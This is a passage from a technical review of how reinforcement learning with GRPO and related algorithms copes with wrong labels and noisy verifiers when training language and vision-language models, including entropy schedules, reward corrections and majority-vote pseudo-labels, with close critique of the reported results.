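Clean labels raised the GUI score by 11.6 points. At 50% noise the score was six points lower than with clean labels, so the wrong labels removed about half the benefit. Xu and colleagues describe GRPO as moderately robust because the score dropped by only six points. In classification, the model kept about four fifths of its gain with the same share of wrong labels.

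The number of passes may explain the difference. An inactive label contributes nothing to training, and 24 passes leave more time to make up for that than four do. The GUI runs had only 1,000 steps, and according to the published settings, each step covered two screenshots. At 50% noise, both screenshots in a step would have wrong labels about a quarter of the time.

With every label wrong, classification accuracy fell 4.5 points below its starting level, while GUI accuracy barely changed. This fits the values of J for 37 classes, which are 0.18 at 80% noise and −0.03 when all the labels are wrong. A wrong answer is also much more likely to match a wrong label by accident when the label is a breed than when it is a small box, and the classification model had no KL penalty to keep it near its starting point.

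Across the other models, the size of the loss depends on how much each model had to learn. All scores below are for GUI grounding with plain GRPO.

| Model | Before training | 100% noise | 50% noise | 20% noise | Clean labels | Share of clean gain kept at 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 11.2% | 17.0% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 49% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37.2% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 63% |
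| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.6% | 71.0% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 82.2% | 48% |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 48.6% | 49.2% | 56.8% | 63.2% | 66.8% | 45% |

With 50% label noise, Qwen2-VL-2B lost 22.4 points and Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 6.0, but each lost about half its gain from training. A loss in points is therefore a poor measure of robustness without the model's starting score.

Xu and colleagues attribute the tolerance to what they call self-gating. If all eight rollouts give the right answer to a mislabelled question, they all earn zero, so the question has no effect. This is one way a label can be inactive, so self-gating does not protect against active labels.

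Xu and colleagues repeated the run with 100% noise using other coordinate formats and image sizes, to check that the result did not depend on image processing. Qwen2.5-VL-3B stayed between 69.8 and 70.6%. The researchers conclude that noise tolerance is a property of GRPO itself. But a model trained only on wrong boxes can learn nothing useful from them, so a stable score shows only that the labels did no harm.

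In another experiment, they kept 500 clean GUI examples and added wrongly labelled ones.

| Wrong examples added | Noise share | Plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82.2% |
| 50 | 9% | 79.4% |
| 100 | 17% | 80.8% |
| 150 | 23% | 78.0% |
| 200 | 29% | 77.6% |
| 250 | 33% | 78.0% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the peak at 100 added wrong examples, but every run with added wrong examples scored below the 82.2% from the clean examples alone. The number of clean examples stayed the same, so a shortage of them cannot explain the lower scores. But if the runs kept to 1,000 steps, the wrong examples may have taken up steps that would otherwise have gone to clean ones. The differences are also small for a test of 500 questions, where the standard error of the difference between two runs is up to about 2.8 points.

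ScreenSpot already contained errors before noise was added. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OS-ATLAS*, found misplaced boxes, misspelled instructions and references to elements that were not on the screen, and released a corrected version. The runs with "0% noise" and the test therefore probably both included some wrong labels.

### Raising entropy, then lowering it

The defence that Xu and colleagues propose changes how varied the model's outputs are during training. It does this through entropy, which for one position in a rollout is

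H = −Σ π(v) · log π(v)

where π(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Averaging over all positions and all rollouts gives a single value, H̄.

The rewards and advantages stay as they are in plain GRPO. The method only adds an entropy term to the GRPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

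first stage: loss = L_GRPO − 0.01 · H̄

second stage: loss = L_GRPO + 0.01 · H̄

In the first stage, higher entropy lowers the loss, so the model tries more varied answers. This should keep it from settling on wrong labels early. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, and varied answers also make such groups more likely. In the second stage, the entropy term changes sign, and the model concentrates on the answers it now prefers.

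Xu and colleagues describe the switch as the point where average entropy stops rising, about 80% of the way through training. The algorithm itself switches at a fixed step, which is step 800 of 1,000 for ScreenSpot. In a run with only wrong labels, entropy rose to about four times its initial value by step 800, then fell to about a fifth of that peak, slightly below where it began.

The order of the stages matters. Lowering entropy first and raising it afterwards gave 70.2% at 100% noise, 76.8% at 50% and 79.8% with clean labels, which is 3.4 to 5.6 points below the proposed order. Xu and colleagues also tried treating correct and wrong labels differently, which requires knowing which labels are wrong. At 50% noise, raising entropy on the wrongly labelled examples and lowering it on the others gave 78.0%, compared with 80.2% for the two-stage schedule applied to every example.

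### Gains by task and noise share

The next table compares three uses of entropy with plain GRPO, again for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Noise share | GUI, lower throughout | GUI, raise throughout | GUI, two stages | Classification, lower throughout | Classification, raise throughout | Classification, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.2 | +0.8 | +1.4 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
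| 20% | −2.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| 40% | −2.2 | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 50% | +1.2 | +1.6 | +4.0 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| 60% | +1.6 | +0.8 | +3.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 80% | +3.2 | +2.2 | +5.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| 100% | +2.2 | +2.6 | +4.8 | +4.6 | −3.7 | −0.4 |

In GUI grounding, the two-stage method raised the score by 3.6 to 5.0 points when at least half the labels were wrong, but by less than 1.5 points when fewer were wrong. In classification, it always changed the score by less than a point. Large effects in classification appeared only when every label was wrong. In that case, lowering entropy throughout training kept the model at its original accuracy, while raising it throughout made the model worse.

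More varied answers carry a risk that may explain the difference between the tasks. A model that names more breeds at random is more likely to name the wrong breed given by the label, and training then reinforces that answer. Exploration can thus turn inactive labels into active ones. When the label is a small box on a large screen, varied answers hardly ever match a wrong label, so the model benefits from variety with little risk.

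Xu and colleagues compared four switching points on the same 500 test questions used for the main results, and the one they chose gave the highest score at each noise share tested. The gain of 1.4 points with clean labels depends on that choice, because switching at step 500, 700 or 900 gave a lower score than plain GRPO. The gains at 50% and 100% noise are more secure, because all four switching points beat plain GRPO by at least 2.6 points.

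The improvement at 100% noise cannot come from the labels, since none was correct. The entropy terms must have caused it, perhaps by making the model choose its preferred answer more consistently. They may also account for part of the gain at other noise levels. A run with the entropy schedule but no rewards would measure their effect.

A chart in the 2026 conference version of *From Exploration to Exploitation* includes three controls that don't use the supplied labels. Judging by the order of its bars, their scores appear to be 73.6% for random rewards, 70.8% for a format reward and 81.2% for majority voting, which uses the model's own majority answers as labels. Plain GRPO with 80% wrong labels reached 72.0%, less than the random rewards. Majority voting beat the two-stage method at every noise share of 40% or more, and the caption does not list it among the methods that the two-stage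 schedule outperforms. For this model, which was already right about 70% of the time, discarding badly corrupted labels and using majority voting would have worked better than defending against the labels' errors.

For early training, the *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes dropping the examples that the model never solves. This might also work well against random boxes. It would remove nearly all of them, and also some hard examples with correct labels, but it would not remove boxes that are only slightly misplaced.

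### Results on other models and tests

The two-stage schedule did worse than plain GRPO on the weakest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, which scored 11.2% before training. The gap was 2.6 points at 100% noise, 7.6 at 50% and 5.6 at 20%. Xu and colleagues suggest that early exploration can amplify a weak model's errors before it has found a correct answer. They give the same reason for the poor result in classification with only wrong labels. It is less convincing there, because the model started at 59.2% and would have earned no reward for finding the correct breed when every label was wrong.

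Qwen2-VL-7B gained 8.6 points from the method at 50% noise but lost 2.6 at 100%. InternVL-3.5-2B, from a different model family, gained between 1.0 and 6.6 points at the five noise shares tested, but at 50%, lowering entropy throughout worked slightly better than the method for this model.

To rule out contamination, Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MMBench-GUI L2, which was published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model scored 45.0% before training. After plain GRPO, it scored 55.0% with clean labels, 53.6% with half the labels wrong and 47.0% with all of them wrong. The two-stage method scored 55.0%, 53.8% and 49.4%, so it made a clear difference only when all the labels were wrong. Raising or lowering entropy throughout training was better at every share tested.

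The results were more favourable to the two-stage method when the models trained on ScreenSpot were tested on MMBench-GUI L2. It led plain GRPO by 3.6 points both with clean labels and at 50% noise, and by 2.6 points at 100% noise.

The last image task was object detection, in which the model draws boxes around objects. A box earned a reward if its intersection over union (IoU) with the label was at least 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Qwen2-VL-2B trained on 975 labels from 65 kinds of object, and the test used 15 other kinds. Its mean average precision, a standard detection score, was 9.56 before training, 16.00 after training on clean labels and 15.94 after training with half the labels wrong. Random boxes did almost no damage, probably because the model had to reproduce most of a wrong box to earn its reward. With half the labels wrong,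 the two-stage method raised the score to 19.47, but raising entropy throughout training gave the same score.

### Video labels with consistent errors

Annotators of real images and videos can make the same kind of mistake many times. In video temporal grounding, a model reads a description of an event and gives the event's start and end times in a video. For *TimeLens* (2025), annotators re-examined Charades-STA, a popular test of this skill, and found inaccurate annotations in 34.9% of the examples and repeated descriptions of the same event in 20.6%. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) reports that the *TimeLens* team rewrote 66.3% of the annotations. The *TimeLens* team also found a higher error rate in a sample of training data from other collections than in the tests.

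A reward that grows with IoU encourages a model to copy such errors. Suppose an event lasts from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds, but the annotator marked its start three seconds too early. The exact answer then has an IoU of 0.78 with the label, while a rollout that repeats the early start has an IoU of 1. If annotators often mark starts too early, the model can get more reward on many videos by also marking them too early.

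Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, examined three public models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with IoU rewards. On the original Charades-STA labels, the three models beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 12.2 to 20.1 points. Jin and colleagues then scored the same predictions against corrected labels, using 870 questions that appear in both the original and the corrected test, and the three models fell to the level of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

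These models did learn something about video. When Jin and colleagues moved an event to another part of a video, the trained models' answers moved with it 15 to 21 points more often than the untrained model's. But much of the disagreement between the two sets of labels came from how long the annotators typically made their intervals. TimeLens-8B, a model trained on re-annotated data, scored 41.7% on the original labels. When Jin and colleagues kept the midpoint of each of its answers but set every interval to eight seconds, its score rose to 67.8%.

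## Correcting the reward or the update rule

Correcting labels by hand, as the *TimeLens* annotators did for video, takes a lot of work. Several groups have instead kept the labels and changed how training uses the rewards. Their methods recover some of the accuracy lost to random flips but have not repaired the damage from wrong labels. When Zhu and Kang tested five modified algorithms with half the labels wrong, they all scored 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points below GRPO with correct labels.

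### The backward correction

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat a faulty verifier as a source of random flips, with one error rate for correct rollouts (FNR) and another for wrong ones (FPR). Their backward correction replaces each observed reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

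The denominator is Youden's index, J. The correction is unbiased, which means that a rollout's corrected reward equals its true reward on average. To see this, note that a correct rollout has an average observed reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one has an average of FPR. The corrected averages are therefore

correct rollout: (1 − FNR − FPR) / J = 1

wrong rollout: (FPR − FPR) / J = 0

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong rollouts and rejects 30% of correct ones, so J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6. An observed reward of 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.6 = −0.17. A correct rollout gets 1.5 70% of the time and −0.17 otherwise, which averages 1. A wrong rollout gets 1.5 10% of the time and −0.17 otherwise, which averages 0.

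Individual rewards become less reliable as J shrinks. With a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of 50%, J is 0.1, and the two possible corrected rewards are 6 and −4. The corrected reward for a correct rollout still averages 1, but it takes many rollouts to get close to that average.

### What group normalisation cancels

GRPO only uses rewards in comparison with the rest of the group, and this undoes the correction. If the observed rewards in a group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the corrected rewards have mean (μ − FPR)/J and, for a positive J, standard deviation σ/J. The advantage of a rollout with observed reward r is then

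[ (r − FPR)/J − (μ − FPR)/J ] / (σ/J) = (r − μ)/σ

This is the same advantage as without the correction. Subtracting the mean removes FPR, and dividing by the standard deviation removes J.

Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its corrected advantage is (r − μ)/J. If the error rates are the same for every rollout, the correction multiplies every advantage in training by the same number, 1.67 in the example. The useful signal and the random error both grow by that factor, so their ratio stays the same.

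El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, point out the cancellation in GRPO and propose a new divisor. They correct the rewards, subtract the group's mean, and then divide by √Z, where Z estimates how much the rewards would vary if the verifier made no errors:

Z = Var(corrected rewards) − [ m·FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − m)·FPR(1 − FPR) ] / J²

Here m is the mean corrected reward in the group, and the subtracted term is the extra variance from random flips. With a very large group, √Z would equal the standard deviation of the clean rewards, and the average update would match that of clean training.

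Small groups give a much rougher estimate. The next table applies the formula to a group of eight, again with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%.

| Rewarded rollouts | Advantage of each in plain GRPO | Estimated clean variance, Z | Advantage of each with √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | 0.083 | +5.05 |
| 2 | +1.73 | 0.262 | +2.44 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 0.321 | +1.47 |
| 5 | +0.77 | 0.202 | +1.39 |
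| 6 | +0.58 | −0.016 | set by the floor |
| 7 | +0.38 | −0.333 | set by the floor |

A variance cannot be negative, so El Mansouri and colleagues raise any value of Z below a small positive floor to that floor. Dividing by the square root of a tiny floor produces very large advantages. With these error rates, a question that the model always answers correctly would receive six or seven rewards in about half its groups. The reward differences within those groups are pure noise, and the corrected divisor could amplify them.

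### Results of noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method with reward models instead of an answer key. To estimate the two error rates, they set aside 20% of the training questions and altered half of the correct answers, by changing numbers in mathematics or adding bugs to programs. They counted how often each reward model accepted an altered answer or rejected a correct one. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, so this gave them about 747 altered and 747 correct answers, enough to estimate J to within 0.11 with 95% confidence.

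The rates may not hold during training, because a model's own mistakes can be harder to spot than a changed number. A wrong estimate matters little in Dr. GRPO, since it only changes the common multiplier, 1/J. The table gives the Dr. GRPO results on GSM8K and on APPS, a collection of programming problems.

| Task | Trained model | Reward model | Multiplier, 1/J | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain, points |
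|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 2.2 | 72.6% | 74.9% | +2.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 1.7 | 70.9% | 73.2% | +2.3 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 2.2 | 64.0% | 68.5% | +4.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 1.7 | 52.5% | 59.2% | +6.7 |
| APPS | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 4.2 | 9.0% | 10.5% | +1.5 |
| APPS | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 4.2 | 8.6% | 8.7% | +0.1 |

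The largest gains, 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code, thus come from an algorithm in which the correction only rescales the advantages. Rescaling can still help by making each update larger, although optimisers such as Adam largely undo that, and by increasing the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. Multiplying the advantages by 1.7 shifts that balance as much as cutting the penalty's weight to 59% of its value. A run with uncorrected rewards and a weaker penalty would show whether the correction does anything beyond shifting this balance.

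El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped correct rewards at random. Qwen3-4B scored 52.2% on the MATH benchmark when trained with clean rewards and 39.5% with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives. The correction raised the score to 45.2%, recovering 44% of the loss. It recovered a quarter of the loss with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives. Llama-3.2-3B lost less than two points in either setting, so there was little to recover.

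Correcting the rewards without changing the divisor should have no effect in GRPO itself, so those runs help check how much results vary by chance. All three pairs of error sources below are for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K.

| Source of errors | Uncorrected | Corrected rewards, usual divisor | Corrected rewards, √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips (20% false positives, 10% false negatives) | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
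| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

With the Llama reward model, two training procedures that are mathematically the same ended 3.7 points apart, so the difference must come from chance or from some detail of the software. El Mansouri and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the rewards and the divisor both need correcting, but by their own algebra the correction to the rewards cancels. The difference is larger than any of the gains from √Z, which run from 2.2 to 2.8 points. Those gains are all in the same direction, which is some evidence that √Z helps, but each could be chance.

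The same doubt applies to an experiment with randomly flipped rewards, in which Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% on GSM8K with corrected noisy rewards and 65.7% with clean ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. Gupta and Joshi count the paper among several whose central results rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of model and judge. They also note that the main runs left out GRPO's usual clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised the score with uncorrected noisy rewards by about six points, nearly as much as the best correction did.

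### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate. It changes the weight that each rollout has in the update so that the average update points in the same direction as with clean rewards. The following weights have this property:

rewarded rollout: FNR

unrewarded rollout: FNR − 1

For a correct rollout, the average weight is (1 − FNR)·FNR + FNR·(FNR − 1) = 0. For a wrong one, it is FPR·FNR + (1 − FPR)(FNR − 1) = −J. So on average, training has no net effect on correct rollouts and pushes wrong ones down with strength J. In the earlier example, with a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%, accepted rollouts get a weight of +0.3 and rejected ones −0.7. Correct rollouts average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6.

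The forward correction doesn't require knowing the false positive rate, which affects only the size of the update. It also doesn't divide by J, so its weights stay between −1 and 1 however noisy the verifier is. This is consistent with the report by Cai and colleagues that the forward correction converged faster than the backward one and remained stable under heavier noise.

Both weights equal the observed reward minus the constant 1 − FNR. If GRPO subtracted the group's mean afterwards, it would cancel that constant and undo the whole correction. Gupta and Joshi give this as the reason the corrections come after group normalisation, but the published algorithm of El Mansouri and colleagues corrects first and replaces the divisor. After normalisation, the positive and negative advantages in a group add up to zero. A weight that depends on the verdict can shift this balance, which is the remaining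 source of any gain.

To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues use an appeal mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks some of the answers the rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 rollouts, and the small model accepts 6 of 60 sampled rejections. Then about 60 of the 600 rejected rollouts are probably correct, and the false negative rate is 60 / (400 + 60), or 13%, provided the accepted rollouts are all correct. If the small model also mistakenly accepted one in twenty wrong answers, the estimate would rise to 18%.

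When a simulated verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. Noise could also damage abilities outside mathematics. Without a correction, Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 73.9% to 43.9% on the school science questions of ARC-c.

With real verifiers, correction gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Real rule-based checkers probably leave less to correct. In one measurement by Cai and colleagues, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.9. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.5.

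### Five algorithms at 50% wrong labels

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong labels, along with four algorithms that other researchers had developed mainly to stabilize training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B after replacing half the labels with the model's own re-checked wrong answers.

| Algorithm | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation |
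| TIS (truncated importance sampling) | Corrects for small differences between the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them |
| DAPO | Drops groups with equal rewards, raises the upper clipping limit and penalises overlong answers |
| SAPO | Replaces fixed clipping with adaptive clipping |
| Forward correction | Reweights the update using the noise rate, which Zhu and Kang supplied |

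None of the five methods beat plain GRPO on the same noisy labels by more than two points on every test, and none had a higher pass@k. On the AIME, models trained on the noisy labels gave answers over 300 tokens shorter than models trained on correct labels did, and TIS and DAPO produced some of the shortest.

Zhu and Kang tested the clipping in DAPO and SAPO only weakly, because they made a single update per batch, which left hardly anything to clip. Their results therefore do not show how these methods would handle wrong labels when training reuses each batch several times.

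DAPO's removal of groups with equal rewards can increase the share of wrong labels that reach the model. The filter removes inactive wrong labels but keeps active ones, and it also drops correctly labelled questions that are too easy or too hard. If half the labels are wrong and all of these are active, while 70% of the correctly labelled questions give unequal rewards, then 59% of the remaining groups have wrong labels. TIS used the same filter in this experiment.

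Of the five, only the forward correction was designed for noisy rewards, and Zhu and Kang gave it an advantage by supplying the true share of wrong labels. However, that share equals the false negative rate only if the model is equally accurate on clean and mislabelled questions. For the model described earlier, which solved 60% of the clean questions and 20% of the mislabelled ones, the false negative rate is 25% although half the labels are wrong.

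Zhu and Kang also tried the forward correction on the human errors in BIRD, with a noise rate of 62%. Models trained with it finished 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the corrected items, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 points below for plain GRPO. The forward correction made the result much worse for GPT-OSS-120B.

### Why an error rate cannot repair a wrong label

The proof that the backward correction is unbiased averages over many verdicts on the same kind of rollout. Averaging works when verdicts flip at random, but not when a label is wrong, because a wrong label gives that kind of rollout the same verdict every time. An error rate for the whole dataset also does not identify which questions have wrong labels.

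If a developer corrects rewards using a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30% for the whole dataset, the earlier group of eight rollouts with the wrong label 15 still trains the model in the wrong direction. The two rollouts that answered 15 get a corrected reward of 1.5, and the four correct ones get −0.17, so the model still learns to prefer 15. The same is true of any correction that gives rewarded rollouts a higher value than unrewarded ones.

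Knowing the error rates for this particular question would only partly help. With its FNR of 1, FPR of 0.5 and J of −0.5, the backward correction gives −1 to each 15 and +1 to every other answer. The average reward is then 1 for correct rollouts and 0 for wrong ones, consistent with the proof. The correction can therefore discourage the wrong label, 15, but it can't distinguish the correct answer, 12, from the stray answers 9 and 20, because all three get +1.

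For the unmatched label 31, J is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows error rates to differ between questions, but it assumes that J is always positive, which rules out both labels. Their experiments used one pair of rates for each reward model, and they leave estimating rates for each question to future work.

### Learning only from rejected rollouts

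Another approach is to ignore the less reliable of the verifier's two verdicts. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checks whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. For example, a program that fails a sample test has a bug, but one that passes may still fail on other inputs. The table gives figures for Qwen3-4B's answers before training.

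| Benchmark | Check | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that the check rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and basic constraints | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | A language model looking for errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

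The 100% entries hold by construction, because Xu and colleagues treat passing these checks as necessary for being correct. This assumes that the checks contain no mistakes, which the audits of programming tests give reason to doubt.

Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) gives no direct reward to accepted rollouts and makes rejected ones less likely. Each rejected rollout adds the loss

(2/β) · log( 1 + (π/π_ref)^β )

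where π is the rollout's probability under the current model, π_ref its probability under the reference model, and β a setting that controls how quickly the penalty fades. At first π equals π_ref, and the push on the rollout's log-probability has strength 1. With β = 1, the strength falls to 0.18 once the rollout is ten times less likely than under the reference model. This keeps training from pushing down the same failure indefinitely.

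The method also multiplies the loss by the share of answers in the group that the verifier accepted. If the verifier rejected them all, the question has no effect on the update. Xu and colleagues reason that making failed answers less likely is useful only if the model has better answers that can become more likely instead.

Qwen3-4B's average pass@16 over the five benchmarks was 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. Most of the improvement was in code and logic. On OlympiadBench, the only mathematics test, NOPO was 0.9 points ahead of GRPO for the smaller model and 0.5 points behind for the larger. Pass@16 counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct, so these scores do not show whether single attempts also became more accurate.

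*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) had already found that learning from failures worked in mathematics with a reliable verifier. But the assumption behind NOPO fails when the reference answer is wrong. With 15 as the label, only a third of the rejections are right, and both acceptances are wrong.

Across a whole dataset, wrong labels can make acceptances more reliable than rejections. If a model is right half the time, half the labels are wrong, and 13% of the model's wrong answers on mislabelled questions match the label, then about 88% of its accepted rollouts are correct, but only 65% of its rejected ones are wrong. In that case, NOPO would be learning from the less reliable verdicts.

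The method also avoids reinforcing bad acceptances less than its name suggests. Probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing rejected answers down pushes the accepted ones up. Suppose that each final answer has its own adjustable score (a logit), and that the model's probabilities match the shares in the group of eight. A first update with the label 15 would then change the scores in these proportions:

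| Final answer | Rollouts | Change with Dr. GRPO | Change with NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | 4 | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| 15 (wrong label) | 2 | +1.50 | +0.38 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.06 |

NOPO makes the same update at a quarter of the size, because the verifier accepted a quarter of the group. For any reward that is either 0 or 1, rewarding every success by 1 and penalising every failure by 1 differ only by a constant, which has no effect on the average update. NOPO's gains must therefore come from other features, such as the fading penalty, the extra weight on questions with many accepted answers, or different random variation in small groups.

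Under NOPO, a wrong label that the model can produce thus still pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Its influence shrinks when matches are rare, but so does the influence of a correct label on a hard question. Wrong labels like those of Zhu and Kang, which the model gives often, would keep relatively more of their influence. An inactive label such as 31 has no effect because its group weight is zero. Without that weight, the method would lower the probability of all eight rollouts, including the four correct ones. Xu and colleagues did not train on reference answers, so their results do not test any of these predictions.

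### A value model that filters rewards

*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic in PPO, the second model that predicts rewards. The method trains the critic to keep only the information it needs for its predictions and to stay sensitive to an answer's wording, in the hope that it will not simply learn to predict the faulty rewards. PPO can combine the critic's predictions at successive tokens, with the final reward counting less for tokens further back. If the final reward's weight falls by 5% per token, a wrong reward has only 0.6% of its original weight 100 tokens earlier, where the critic's predictions dominate.

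The mathematics labels in their experiment came from the model itself. For Qwen3-8B, they sampled five answers to each question and kept the most common one as the label if at least three agreed. The model averaged 35.2% with GRPO, 36.6% with Dr. GRPO and 38.1% with VRPO across seven tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B after some initial fine-tuning, scored 22.4% before this training. Its score fell to 14.4% with GRPO but rose to 23.7% with Dr. GRPO and 25.1% with VRPO.

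VRPO's lead over Dr. GRPO for the weaker model comes almost entirely from a 10-point difference on AIME 2024, equivalent to three questions. The main comparison also has no run with correct labels, so it doesn't measure how much of the damage VRPO repaired.

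## Replacing suspect labels with the model's own majority answer

Yang and colleagues' online label refinement (OLR) replaces a wrong label with the model's own majority answer once that answer looks reliable, whereas the reward corrections described above leave the label in place. With half the labels wrong, OLR raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 36.1% to 44.9% when the wrong labels were inactive, and from 35.5% to 41.9% when they were active. The gains were much smaller for larger models and in slightly different settings. OLR also cannot detect a wrong answer that the model increasingly favours.

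### Training on the majority answer alone

OLR builds on test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which uses no ground-truth labels. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 answers to each question, take the majority answer as the label and train with GRPO on 32 of the 64. They repeat the vote at each step, so the labels change as the model learns. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) explores the same idea under the name self-rewarded training.

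Zuo and colleagues trained models on each test's questions, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Some of these gains probably come from better presentation. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers averaged 2,339 tokens before training, close to the 3,072-token limit, and 624 afterwards.

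The same paper reports the experiment in which 37% of the majority labels but 92% of the rewards were correct. The untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its outputs, which confirms that its wrong answers varied widely. The model solved about 13% of these questions, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time, only about five percentage points less often than the majority labels.

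*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) better explains why wrong votes often do little harm. Each update adds up the gradients of many questions, and each gradient is the direction in which that question would move the model's parameters. For Qwen3 models with 64 to 128 questions per update, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore matters little in a single update unless many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

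In Qwen3-4B-Base, the gradient errors from different questions hardly pointed in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues measured agreement between directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On questions with a wrong majority, the average cosine between the errors was 0.0002, compared with 0.0066 between the gradients from correct labels. The earlier calculation of a critical noise share assumed that what a model learns from a wrong label transfers fully to other questions, which these measurements suggest is too pessimistic for majority answers.

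Errors that follow a common rule can change the direction of the average update. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the average update kept its direction. When they instead flipped the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers, also 20% of the total, its cosine with the correct update fell to 0.29, and at 31% it was −0.13. An annotators' habit such as leaving out DISTINCT is probably more like the length rule than like random flips.

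Training on correct labels still worked better in the end. Before training, the majority of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 questions. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2% for the model trained on majority labels and 84.5% for the model trained on correct ones. The errors of successive updates had a small common component, so they partly added up.

### How a wrong majority takes hold

A majority vote can be wrong because the model favours a wrong answer, or because a small sample missed the answer it favours. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that more rollouts correct only the second kind of error. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. Increasing the number of rollouts from 9 to 65 then lowers the chance of a wrong majority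 from 27% to about 5%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same increase raises that chance from 73% to about 95%.

Training then strengthens whichever answer won. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) calculates the most that one round of training can do. If the majority answer has probability p and the KL penalty has weight β, its new probability is at most

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

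With β = 1, an answer could go from 50% to 73% in one round and to 88% in the next. If the same answer keeps winning the vote and each round makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

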